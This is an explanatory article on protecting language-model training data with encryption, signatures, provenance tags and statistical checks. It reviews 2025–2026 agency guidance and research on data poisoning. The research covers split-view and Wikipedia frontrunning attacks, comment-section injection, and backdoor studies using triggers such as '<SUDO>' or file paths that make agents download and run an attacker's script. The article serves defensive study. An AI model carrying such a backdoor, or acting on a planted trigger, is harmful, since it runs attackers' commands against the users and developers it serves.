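# Technical controls for training data security: FIPS 140-3 encryption, digital signing, provenance tagging and statistical fingerprinting

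## The four controls and the data they protect

Training data is the text, images, code or other records that a machine-learning model learns from. Most of a large language model's training data comes from the public web. Developers clean it and store it in large files that the training machines read. An attacker who can change those records can change what the model does, and an attacker who can copy them gets any private or expensive material they contain. Data poisoning means adding or changing training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants.

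Four technical controls help address these dangers. Encryption makes stolen copies unreadable. US government users look for encryption modules validated to FIPS 140-3, the federal standard laboratories use to test hardware or software that encrypts, signs and handles keys. FIPS 140-3 is not an encryption algorithm, though people often speak of it as one. Digital signatures show who vouched for a file and reveal any later change to it. Provenance tags record where an item came from and what has happened to it since. Statistical fingerprints summarise a whole dataset to reveal shifts in its contents. A related technique, anomaly detection, scores individual records by how much they differ from the rest.

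### From web page to trained model

The running example is an imaginary corpus (the full body of data behind one model) of 1 billion documents averaging 5 KB. Its owner stores the 5 TB total in 5,000 files of 1 GB, called shards, each holding about 200,000 documents. A person who spent one second on each document, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to get through the corpus, so software has to do nearly all the checking.

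Developers collect documents from sources that other people control. They copy web pages with a crawler, a program that fetches pages, or download a dataset that someone else has assembled. Anyone with write access to the source can alter the data at this stage, including site owners, commenters and volunteer editors. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that six government agencies wrote together, describes some less obvious ways to tamper with the data. Some published datasets contain web addresses instead of copies of the pages, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list decides what later downloaders receive from it. Wikipedia takes snapshots twice a month at known times, so an editor can make a change shortly before one, leaving others too little time to revert it.

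In the next stage, curation, engineers remove duplicates, spam and unwanted languages, and sometimes pay contractors to add labels. They work mostly through scripts, so a person who can edit a filter can drop or keep millions of documents with one line of code, without opening any of them. Acceptance, when the organisation takes the data into its corpus and first hashes and signs it, happens around this stage. If the organisation waits until curation is over, it has no cryptographic record of what its own scripts and contractors changed.

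The stored corpus is accessible to administrators, the cloud provider's staff, backup operators and anyone who has stolen a password from one of them. Organisations often keep training data in a single location for quick retrieval, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance on AI supply chains that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries. Keeping so much sensitive material in one place attracts attackers.

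When loading data, the training job copies shards over a network, decrypts them, shuffles the documents and splits them into the word fragments that a language model processes. Whoever controls the loading code can substitute data at this stage without changing the stored files. NSA's joint sheet recommends that software verify the database's certificate when a training run opens it, and that staff abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. During training, the data is usually unencrypted in memory, where the engineers who run the job can read it. Some of it also remains in the finished model. NCSC-NZ lists attacks that let outsiders recover training records from a model, and encrypting the stored files doesn't prevent them.

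A corpus usually changes afterwards, as staff delete documents after a legal complaint, correct labels, or add a new crawl or users' ratings and conversations. Because these staff are authorized to edit the files, a malicious change is hard to tell from routine maintenance. NSA and its partners therefore ask that the person who makes each revision sign it, and that user feedback meet the same security standards as the original training data.

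### Hashes, keys, signatures, tags and fingerprints

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from data, and any change to the data changes the hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and bears no visible relation to the first. A 1 GB shard also produces 64 digits. If an engineer records a shard's hash in January and computes the same hash in June, she can assume the shard has not changed. She has to keep the January hash somewhere safe, because an intruder who edits the shard can compute a new hash and replace the recorded one.

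A symmetric key is a secret number used to both encrypt and decrypt data. For example, suppose the data is 1011, the key is 0110, and the rule is to flip each digit of the data where the key has a 1. The result is 1101, and applying the same rule with the same key restores 1011. Real ciphers such as AES-256, which has 256-bit keys, scramble data far more thoroughly, but they also use the same key in both directions. The training machines must therefore hold the key that encrypted the shards, and anyone who copies that key can read all the data encrypted with it.

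A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps and a public one that she hands out. Suppose a curator, Ana, signs the hash of shard 17. A colleague who has her public key can confirm that her private key made the signature and that the shard has not changed since. An intruder can edit the shard and recompute its hash, but he cannot make Ana's signature for the new value. Her signature is not evidence that she has read the 200,000 documents in the shard.

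A provenance tag is metadata that states where a record or dataset came from and what has been done to it. For example, a tag might state that a document was downloaded from a Portuguese newspaper's website on 3 February 2026, stripped of menus and advertisements, and then machine-translated into English. If the newspaper later reports a security breach, staff can use the tags to find and remove every document that came from its website. Tags can be wrong, though, because the person or program that fills them in can make a mistake or falsify them.

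A dataset fingerprint is a compact statistical summary of a dataset, used to compare it with another dataset or an earlier version. In January, the example corpus might have an average document length of 5.0 KB, with 61 per cent of documents in English and 4 per cent computer code. If the June edition has 52 per cent English and 12 per cent code, something has changed in the sources or the filters, and somebody should investigate. A fingerprint hardly reacts to small changes, which makes it useful for comparing two crawls that share no documents. But this also means it can miss poisoning, which may need very few documents. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports a joint British and Anthropic study in which 250 documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in a language model. In the example corpus, 250 documents are 0.000025 per cent of the total, too few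 to shift any average of this kind noticeably. Finding them requires scoring each document individually.

### Secrecy, integrity and soundness

People who call training data "secure" may mean any of three things. Secrecy means that only authorised people can read the corpus. Integrity means that no record has changed since the organisation accepted it. Soundness means that the records were fit to learn from when the organisation accepted them, and in particular that nobody had planted anything in them.

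These properties can easily fail separately. If a thief copies the shards, the data is no longer secret but remains intact. A disgruntled engineer who rewrites a thousand stored documents destroys their integrity, perhaps without any outsider reading them. Data can also be poisoned before the organisation collects it. If a poisoner puts up a web page in January, the crawler copies it in February, and the organisation hashes and signs the copy on 1 March, every later hash and signature check will succeed even though the record is poisoned. NCSC-NZ and its partners acknowledge this limitation of checksums, hashes and signatures in general, since checking data this way "only verifies integrity against the source" and misses whatever happened before publication.

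Encryption keeps data secret, while hashing and signing protect its integrity after it is accepted. If the original publisher also signed the data, a buyer can extend that guarantee back to the day of publication, but no further. No comparably strong control exists for soundness. Provenance tags give staff a reason to trust some documents more than others, and statistical searches find suspicious data. In NSA's sheet, the agencies quote an earlier warning that signed provenance metadata does not by itself let anyone determine whether content is true. They also decline to prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data out of web-scale collections, saying that research is still under way, and call this filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

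The sheet takes its definition of "integrity" from the US intelligence community's data lexicon, where it means the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, pedigree and lineage, among other things. That definition uses the narrower sense, that nobody has unexpectedly changed the data, only for data in transit. A supplier who promises "data integrity" in the narrow sense is not promising that the data is sound.

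### The information sheet of May 2025

The US National Security Agency (NSA) released the sheet on 22 May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote it mainly for defence contractors, owners of national security systems, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure that use AI systems in daily operations. Companies that train large models from scratch are not the main audience, but a long chapter on the data supply chain applies to them and to curators of public datasets. The chapter's advice is that organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data should not use it until some trust infrastructure is in place. If the documents in the example corpus came from a crawl, an owner without those resources would have to stop using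 them to follow this advice.

The core of the sheet is a list of ten practices.

| Practice | What the agencies recommend | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Authoritative sources; a signed, append-only database of changes | Provenance tags |
| 2. Integrity in storage and transport | Checksums and cryptographic hashes | Signing |
| 3. Digital signatures | Quantum-resistant signatures on originals and on each revision | Signing |
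| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Zero Trust architecture; secure enclaves for processing | None of the four |
| 5. Classification and access | Sensitivity classes, with access controls to match | None of the four |
| 6. Encryption | Protection at rest, in transit and during processing; AES-256 | Encryption |
| 7. Secure storage | Storage devices that comply with FIPS 140-3 | Encryption |
| 8. Privacy techniques | Data masking, differential privacy, federated learning | None of the four |
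| 9. Secure deletion | Cryptographic erasure, block erasure or overwriting of drives | None of the four |
| 10. Risk assessment | Repeated assessments under NIST frameworks | None of the four |

The ten practices do not include statistical checks, so an organisation could follow all ten without ever searching its data for poisoned samples. The agencies recommend such checks later, in the chapter on maliciously modified data. There they advise "anomaly detection" before training and a search for poisoned samples through integrity checks, "statistical deviation" or pattern recognition, but they do not specify an algorithm or a threshold.

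All of this is advice. In its press release, NSA (2025) encouraged organisations to adopt the practices, and the sheet's disclaimer offers the contents "as is", without warranties. For general security measures, the agencies refer readers to NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. But they specify no baseline, as *CISA Releases AI Data Security Guidance* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) notes, so they leave open which of the catalogue's controls should apply. A company can claim to follow the sheet, but there is no test to check that claim.

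The phrase "statistical fingerprinting" comes from a law firm's summary, Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025), and does not appear in the sheet. The summary names all four controls together: FIPS 140-3 encryption, digital signing, automated metadata tagging, and statistical fingerprinting to audit high-risk subsets of the data. The firm attributes the last to the agencies, but no agency seems to have published such a list of four. The summary also refers to "algorithms compliant with FIPS 140-3", although the standard covers modules, and it misdescribes the attack through expired domains as selective manipulation of different subsets of the data. Someone who has to show compliance should work from the sheet and treat fingerprinting as a reasonable reading of "statistical deviation" that has no official definition.

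### Official guidance since then

The sheet appears to have had only one version. The US copy is marked version 1.0, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives 23 May 2025 as the date its edition was both first published and last updated. Trade press was still citing the 2025 text ahead of a defence conference planned for February 2027.

The main addition from the same group of agencies is the supply-chain guidance already mentioned. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it on 16 October 2025, and an expanded edition followed on 6 March 2026 with Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and, for the United States, NSA. The change log (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, 2026) lists a new part on quarantine and testing. Organisations should put outside data on isolated systems, scan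 it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move it to internal storage only once it has passed. Data is therefore accepted when it leaves quarantine, a point the 2025 data security sheet had left vague. The new guidance has less on cryptography than that sheet and refers readers back to it for data security. Its measures for data include neither fingerprinting nor FIPS 140-3.

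NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI systems, and took comments until 30 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, the draft would have organisations verify the provenance and integrity of training data as rigorously as they do for software and hardware. That is a demanding standard, because software suppliers have signed their releases for years but few web pages carry a signature of any kind. At a workshop in January 2026, NIST collected views for the next draft and reported on its work on overlays that adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to AI systems. The 2025 sheet lacks controls specific enough for an auditor to check, and the overlays could in time supply some.

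## Working out which attacks the controls have to meet

A hash can only reveal changes made after someone computed it, so which control can catch an attack depends largely on when the attack happens. The table lists five attacks, roughly in the order they can first happen.

| Attack | When it happens | Would a hash made at acceptance catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing poison for a crawler to collect | Before collection | No |
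| Swapping the content behind a listed web address | After a curator lists the address, before a user downloads from it | No, though an earlier hash by the curator would |
| Changing data in storage or transit | After acceptance | Yes, if the attacker cannot replace the hash too |
| Changing data as an authorised insider | During curation or after acceptance | Only after acceptance, and it would not show whether the change was malicious |
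| Copying the data | Whenever the organisation holds it | No, because the data stays the same |

Anyone can publish a web page or buy a lapsed domain, but tampering with stored data, abusing a staff account or copying shards requires access to the organisation's systems or network. Ordinary measures such as access controls and logging make those three attacks harder, but they don't protect against web pages that belong to someone else. The organisation therefore needs to know how much an outsider can achieve with such pages, and at what price.

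### Lapsed domains and last-minute edits

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing hundreds of terabytes is expensive and copyright or privacy may prevent curators from republishing the pictures. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain on the list, so that users download images other than the ones the curator saw. The attacker cannot alter the captions, which are part of the list.

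Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out what this would have cost. They looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and counted the images on domains that had expired and were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. (The table in their revised edition, which adds three newer datasets, gives a range of 0.01 to 0.61 per cent.) At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

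Older lists were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.5 per cent of PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, but only 0.3 per cent of the English part of LAION-5B, from 2022. Even so, COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to compile, was already exposed on the day of its release in August 2022. An attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images that day for under $1,000.

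To test whether such small shares matter, the team replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. Another version, meant to get a chosen picture flagged as obscene, worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The team also bought six domains from each dataset and logged requests to them for six months, returning only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

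An attacker can carry out frontrunning poisoning without owning the source site. The attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot. Dataset builders use the snapshots rather than the live site, so they get the edited version even if volunteers revert it minutes later.

In 2022, snapshots of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. About 32 per cent of reversions took longer than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of the articles. In 35 other languages, the median estimate was 8.2 per cent and the highest 25.3 per cent, mainly because snapshots of smaller editions are quicker and easier to predict. The team made no edits to test these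 estimates. Rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker far below these totals, but an attacker targeting only a few articles could try again at each snapshot.

These measurements are three to four years old, and some maintainers have acted on them. By the time of the revised edition, six of the datasets came with SHA-256 hashes of the images. Carlini and colleagues had also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. According to a note in the same edition, the hashes in LAION-5B's release cover only the address and caption, so users need to check whether their copy has hashes of the images themselves. Three datasets released after the first edition (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

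For Wikipedia, the team proposed taking snapshots of the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until reviewers had caught up with recent edits. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. In May 2025, NSA and its partners still urged Wikipedia to adopt these remedies and still described the snapshot times as known. But they relied on the 2023 study, so this is weak evidence of what Wikipedia was doing by then.

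### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier researchers assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. In the example corpus, that would be a million documents, which few attackers could place.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough for an attack to succeed, however much clean data surrounds them. The figure of 250 documents comes from this joint study, whose team was mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, and the team mixed 100,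 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In this case, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. The team measured success with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a working backdoor.

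One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size learned the backdoor, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the greater dilution of the poisoned data. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

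This result undermines one of the mitigations in NSA's sheet, published five months earlier. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues did find that a long stretch of training on only clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. But a developer has to know which data is clean to train a model this way.

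In the example corpus, 250 documents are one in 4 million. At the average length, they take up 1.25 MB of the 5 TB, and if they are spread randomly, about 19 shards in 20 contain none of them. A reviewer who reads 10,000 random documents has a 0.25 per cent chance of finding one. For an even chance, she would have to read about 2.8 million, which would take 32 days without a break at one second each. Applying the figure of 250 to this corpus is an extrapolation, because at about four characters per token the corpus holds some 1.25 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as the largest training set in the study.

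The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, the stages in which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant, and that they tried only a narrow range of behaviours. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails. The company also thinks that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data.

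In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The most effective poison was ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, which stated that a certain trigger calls for downloading and running a script from the attacker's site.

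With poison at 0.1 per cent of the tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5 per cent. Clean post-training had not removed the backdoor, and the poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

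But 0.1 per cent of that training set came to about 500,000 documents. When the team used 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed to make a model produce gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poisoned data scored lower, at 0.8 per cent, so neither number is precise. The team did not test such small amounts with the file-path trigger, which was much more effective than the rare string.

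Two other studies from 2026 looked at fine-tuning. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers tried to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent over 161 training runs. They too found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data. The number needed was higher, however. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect, although this depended on the kind of clean data. The planted trait was answering in German, and it spread when the clean examples were number sequences. When the researchers replaced all of these with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell to zero.

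A defender should therefore consider the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the corpus. But the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models without post-training, and an attacker who wants an agent to run commands probably needs several thousand documents or more. That hardly makes the search easier, because even 2,500 documents are only one in 400,000 in the example corpus.

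### Getting in through the comments

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how hard it is to get text into a training set without owning a website. They studied comment sections, which let strangers add text to other people's pages. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and replaced real comments with their own short questions and answers, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the pages through the kind of software that prepares Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus.

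| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, symbols) | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker who picks archived pages at random has to try about 190,000 of them to place 250 comments. If he tries only pages that have comments, roughly one attempt in 25 succeeds, so about 6,300 are enough. A program that posts automatically could make either number of attempts.

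Both numbers are probably too low. Every page in the sample was already in the archive, but a real attacker has to guess which pages the crawler will visit, and the comment has to escape spam filters and moderators until it does. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections in the team's count accepted posts from people without an account. The target of 250 may not apply to comments either, because a short comment could affect a model less than a long document does. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of the planted comments, which averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens.

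Whether a poisoned comment survives also depends on its contents. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this on several kinds of poison, random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, but claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. Rephrasing would therefore stop the gibberish backdoor far more often than ordinary-looking falsehoods. Attackers could not use advertisements to plant poison. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages and found no text advertisements, because browsers fetch the advertisement only when they display the page.

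Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing a controlled amount of poison, all of it favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. The largest model did so 52.5 per cent of the time without poison, 63.7 per cent with poison at 0.001 per cent of the tokens, and 71.5 per cent with poison at 0.1 per cent. Clean instruction training removed most of the effect, leaving the two poisoned models at 53.6 and 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for the clean one.

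Larger models lost more of the effect in this training, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoor better. Both results can be right, because the first team planted a general preference and Hu and colleagues planted a rule tied to a trigger. A developer still cannot count on post-training to undo the effects of whatever gets into the corpus.

### What would give each attack away

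When someone publishes poison for a crawler, the crawler's copy matches the page exactly, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the attack. The defender has to detect the poison from the text or its history. The text might repeat an odd phrase or claim across unrelated sites, but the ordinary prose that Hu and colleagues used would give a filter little to detect. The history is more promising. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main article, flagging pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls for newly added comments. This requires a record of which part of a page each passage came from and when it first appeared.

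A frontrunning edit becomes detectable when a volunteer reverts it shortly after the snapshot. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so a user who waits a day before accepting a snapshot can look for articles that editors have since restored. Carlini and colleagues report that volunteers make about half of their reversions within five minutes and about 90 per cent within a day. This check cannot find edits that no volunteer notices.

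In split-view poisoning, the downloaded file differs from the one the curator saw. The user can detect this only if the curator published a hash of the contents. A difference alone is weak evidence of poisoning. Carlini and colleagues found that about 175 million LAION-400M images had changed within five months of the dataset's release, but they found nothing malicious in the domains they sampled. They therefore looked for domains where the images had changed and registration records showed a new owner. Few domains meet both conditions, so a person can investigate each one.

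If someone tampers with the data in storage or transit, the data that the training job loads will not match the hash recorded at acceptance. The defender has to keep that hash where someone with write access to the shards cannot change it. She also has to check the data after loading, because an attacker who controls the loading code can alter the data without touching the stored files.

An insider's change also produces a hash mismatch, but so does every legitimate correction, so the defender needs to detect changes that nobody requested. Suppose a legal complaint requires the deletion of 40 documents, and the engineer who deletes them also rewrites 300 others. To notice this, a second person has to compare the request with a list of every record that changed. During curation, before any hash exists, the equivalent check is to compare each script's input with its output. Contractors who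 write fine-tuning examples need the same scrutiny, because a fine-tuning set is small and one person may contribute a large part of it.

Copying doesn't alter the data, so the evidence is in the logs of who read the shards, who requested the decryption keys and where the data went. The whole example corpus can be copied over a connection of one gigabit per second in about 11 hours, so a weekly review of the logs comes too late to stop a thief. An unfamiliar account or destination is a better warning sign than the amount of data read, since every complete training run also reads all 5 TB. A thief who takes an encrypted backup and its key can decrypt the backup on his own machines, so the only events to detect are the removal of the backup and the theft of the key.

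## Choosing an encryption module and reading its FIPS 140-3 certificate

Encryption protects a stolen backup only if the module that encrypted it works correctly and keeps its keys secret. Buyers can rarely check this themselves, because a faulty module's output can look as random as a sound module's. They can at least rely on an independent laboratory's tests if the module has a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

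### What the laboratory tests

A vendor who wants a certificate hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), NIST runs this programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and its staff review every report. FIPS 140-3 refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, for the detailed requirements. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major technical changes from the previous version, FIPS 140-2.

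The laboratory checks that the module's algorithms are on the approved list and that the module computes them correctly. To test AES, for example, a tester can give the module a known key and known data, then compare the output with the correct answer. The laboratory also checks whether the module tests itself at start-up and how it handles keys, including whether it can erase them. At the higher levels, hardware must reveal or resist physical tampering. The tests do not cover the application that calls the module or the people who manage its keys, according to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026).

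The standard has four Security Levels. The table lists each level's main requirements, taken partly from SecureW2's vendor guide *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, and a possible use for training data.

| Level | Main requirements | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms; no physical protection | A software library that encrypts shards on an ordinary server |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering; operators must prove their role | A storage appliance in a shared data centre |
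| 3 | Resistance to tampering; operators must prove their individual identity | A hardware security module (HSM), a device that holds keys and uses them internally |
| 4 | The strongest physical protection, including against abnormal temperature and voltage | A key-holding device at a site the owner does not control |

NSA's 2025 sheet recommends Level 3 for data storage, using the definition in FIPS 140-2. The advice still makes sense because the old standard had the same four levels, but someone buying a device now should look for Level 3 under FIPS 140-3.

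The difference between role and identity matters when investigating a theft. If three administrators share an operator's password on a Level 2 device, the log may record only that "the operator" exported a key. On a Level 3 device, each of them must log in individually, so an investigator can tell who exported the key. Level 3 hardware must also hinder anyone who opens the case, typically by erasing the keys.

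This protection is worth paying for if a technician could steal the device, but it does little against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. The owner of the example corpus might therefore encrypt the 5,000 shards with a Level 1 library and keep the most important keys in a Level 3 HSM.

A higher level doesn't guarantee fewer flaws, either. In Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University explains that products evaluated at higher levels in her team's data had less severe vulnerabilities, but not noticeably fewer. Most of that data comes from Common Criteria, a separate certification scheme with its own levels, so it is only indirect evidence about FIPS 140-3.

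### Reading one entry

NIST publishes an entry for every certificate. Certificate 5581, from November 2026, belongs to the Go Cryptographic Module, a library that encrypts data for programs written in Go. A company might use such a program to encrypt shards of training data before uploading them.

| Field | Entry for certificate 5581 | What it means for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Module name | Go Cryptographic Module | The certificate covers the library, not the upload program that uses it |
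| Standard | FIPS 140-3 | The module met the current standard |
| Status | Active | Federal agencies may use it in new systems |
| Sunset date | 12 November 2031 | The certificate then leaves the active list |
| Overall level | 1 | No physical protection |
| Module type | Software | The server it runs on needs protection of its own |
| Caveat | Valid "when operated in approved mode"; no assurance about keys loaded from outside | Settings and the source of the keys matter |
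| Approved algorithms | AES-GCM, AES-CTR, AES-CBC and others, with test number A8028 | Anything not listed is outside the validation |

The caveat about keys is easy to overlook. If an engineer derives the corpus key from the project's name and the year, then loads it into the module, the module will encrypt all 5 TB correctly, but a thief who guesses how the key was derived can still decrypt the data.

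The buyer also needs the exact version. Geomys, the company that maintains the module, obtained test number A8028 for version 1.26.0. The older version 1.0.0 has a separate certificate, number 5247. Developers choose between them with a build setting, and the value "certified" will select newer versions as they pass validation. Two copies of the upload program built from the same source a few months apart could contain different modules, so the developer should record which version each copy contains.

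Approved mode is a configuration in which the module offers its validated functions. Owners can turn it off, often because older software needs an algorithm that is not on the approved list. 808bits reports that, according to a sales engineer at an HSM vendor, over 90 per cent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs run them with FIPS mode disabled. This is one unnamed person's estimate, but an assessor can easily check whether FIPS mode is disabled on a particular device.

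The laboratory tests a module on particular combinations of operating system and hardware, which the vendor lists in the module's security policy document. If the laboratory tested a library on one version of Linux and the training cluster runs another, the cluster is outside the tested configuration. The CMVP lets vendors or users affirm, under certain conditions, that a module also works on an untested platform. That may satisfy an auditor, but no laboratory has tested the module on that platform.

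Sales material can also misrepresent a module's level. *OpenSSL FIPS Provider*, sec-certs' copy of the entry for certificate 4985 in a searchable research database, lists an older OpenSSL module as Level 1 overall and Level 3 for "life-cycle assurance", which concerns how the vendor develops and maintains the module. Calling this a Level 3 module would be misleading because that rating applies only to life-cycle assurance.

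A certificate's status can be active, historical or revoked. Federal agencies should not put historical modules into new systems but may buy them for existing ones. A revoked certificate no longer counts as evidence of compliance. Certificates normally stay active for five years, but NIST can make them historical sooner by retiring an algorithm. For example, NIST's transition table set 1 January 2024 as the date when FIPS 140-3 modules that still encrypted with the old Triple-DES cipher in approved mode would become historical. The buyer should therefore look up the status on the day of purchase instead of relying on the vendor's copy of the certificate.

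### The end of FIPS 140-2

The CMVP began accepting modules for FIPS 140-3 validation in September 2020. FIPS 140-2 certificates could stay active until 21 September 2026, and NIST scheduled any still active to move to the Historical List the next day. NIST's search page returned 754 active certificates shortly after OpenSSL received a new certificate on 13 November.

Suppose a federal agency has a training cluster that encrypts its shards with a FIPS 140-2 module. The agency may keep using the module after it assesses where and how the module is used, which NIST calls a "risk determination". It may also buy more copies for that cluster. If the agency builds a second cluster in 2027, it should choose a FIPS 140-3 module.

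In its 2023 guidance, NIST told agencies that it views unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection, so data encrypted this way counts as plaintext. A private company may still use an unvalidated module unless a contract or regulator requires a validated one.

But many replacements are still waiting for certificates. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, counted 614 modules with FIPS 140-3 certificates, 285 under review and 234 in laboratories, the stage before review. By the end of November, NIST had 181 under review, a drop of more than a third. NIST's *IUT list* (implementations under test) showed 226 in laboratories, about as many as in July.

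The wait for a certificate can exceed a year. OpenSSL (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had submitted version 3.5.4 of its module, and the certificate came 13 months later. A line of SK hynix encrypted drives had been pending review since August 2025. An encryption module for Pure Storage's FlashBlade storage system had been on the laboratory list since March 2024.

Vendors may cite these lists when selling a product. NIST calls the laboratory list "a marketing service for vendors" and has no detailed information about the modules on it. A listing shows that the vendor has a contract and has delivered the module and its documents to a laboratory, but it is not evidence that the module has passed anything.

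FedRAMP gives cloud providers whose old module has become historical three options:

1. They can move to a different module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate.
2. They can keep the historical module until its replacement is certified, and track this as an open vulnerability.
3. They can move to the replacement before it is certified, and track that as an open vulnerability too.

Changing to a different module avoids the open vulnerability but may require rewriting software. Keeping the historical module means using code that a laboratory has tested but that may contain flaws the vendor has since fixed. Moving early means using newer code that the CMVP has not finished checking. FedRAMP does not recommend an option and leaves the decision to the provider. Customers who store a corpus with that provider should ask which option it chose, because "uses FIPS encryption" could describe any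 of them.

### Few modules for quantum-resistant signatures

NSA's sheet recommends quantum-resistant signatures, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers that could forge the signatures commonly used today. NIST's algorithms for these signatures include ML-DSA. A companion algorithm, ML-KEM, lets two computers establish a shared encryption key.

Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, searched 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026 and found 23 that cover either algorithm. Only 14 records, or 1.6 per cent of those searched, cover ML-DSA. Eight of the 14 are for software modules, including two for the same Amazon module, and six are for HSMs. Hurst did not count modules that offer only other quantum-resistant signatures, such as LMS, so the choice may be slightly wider.

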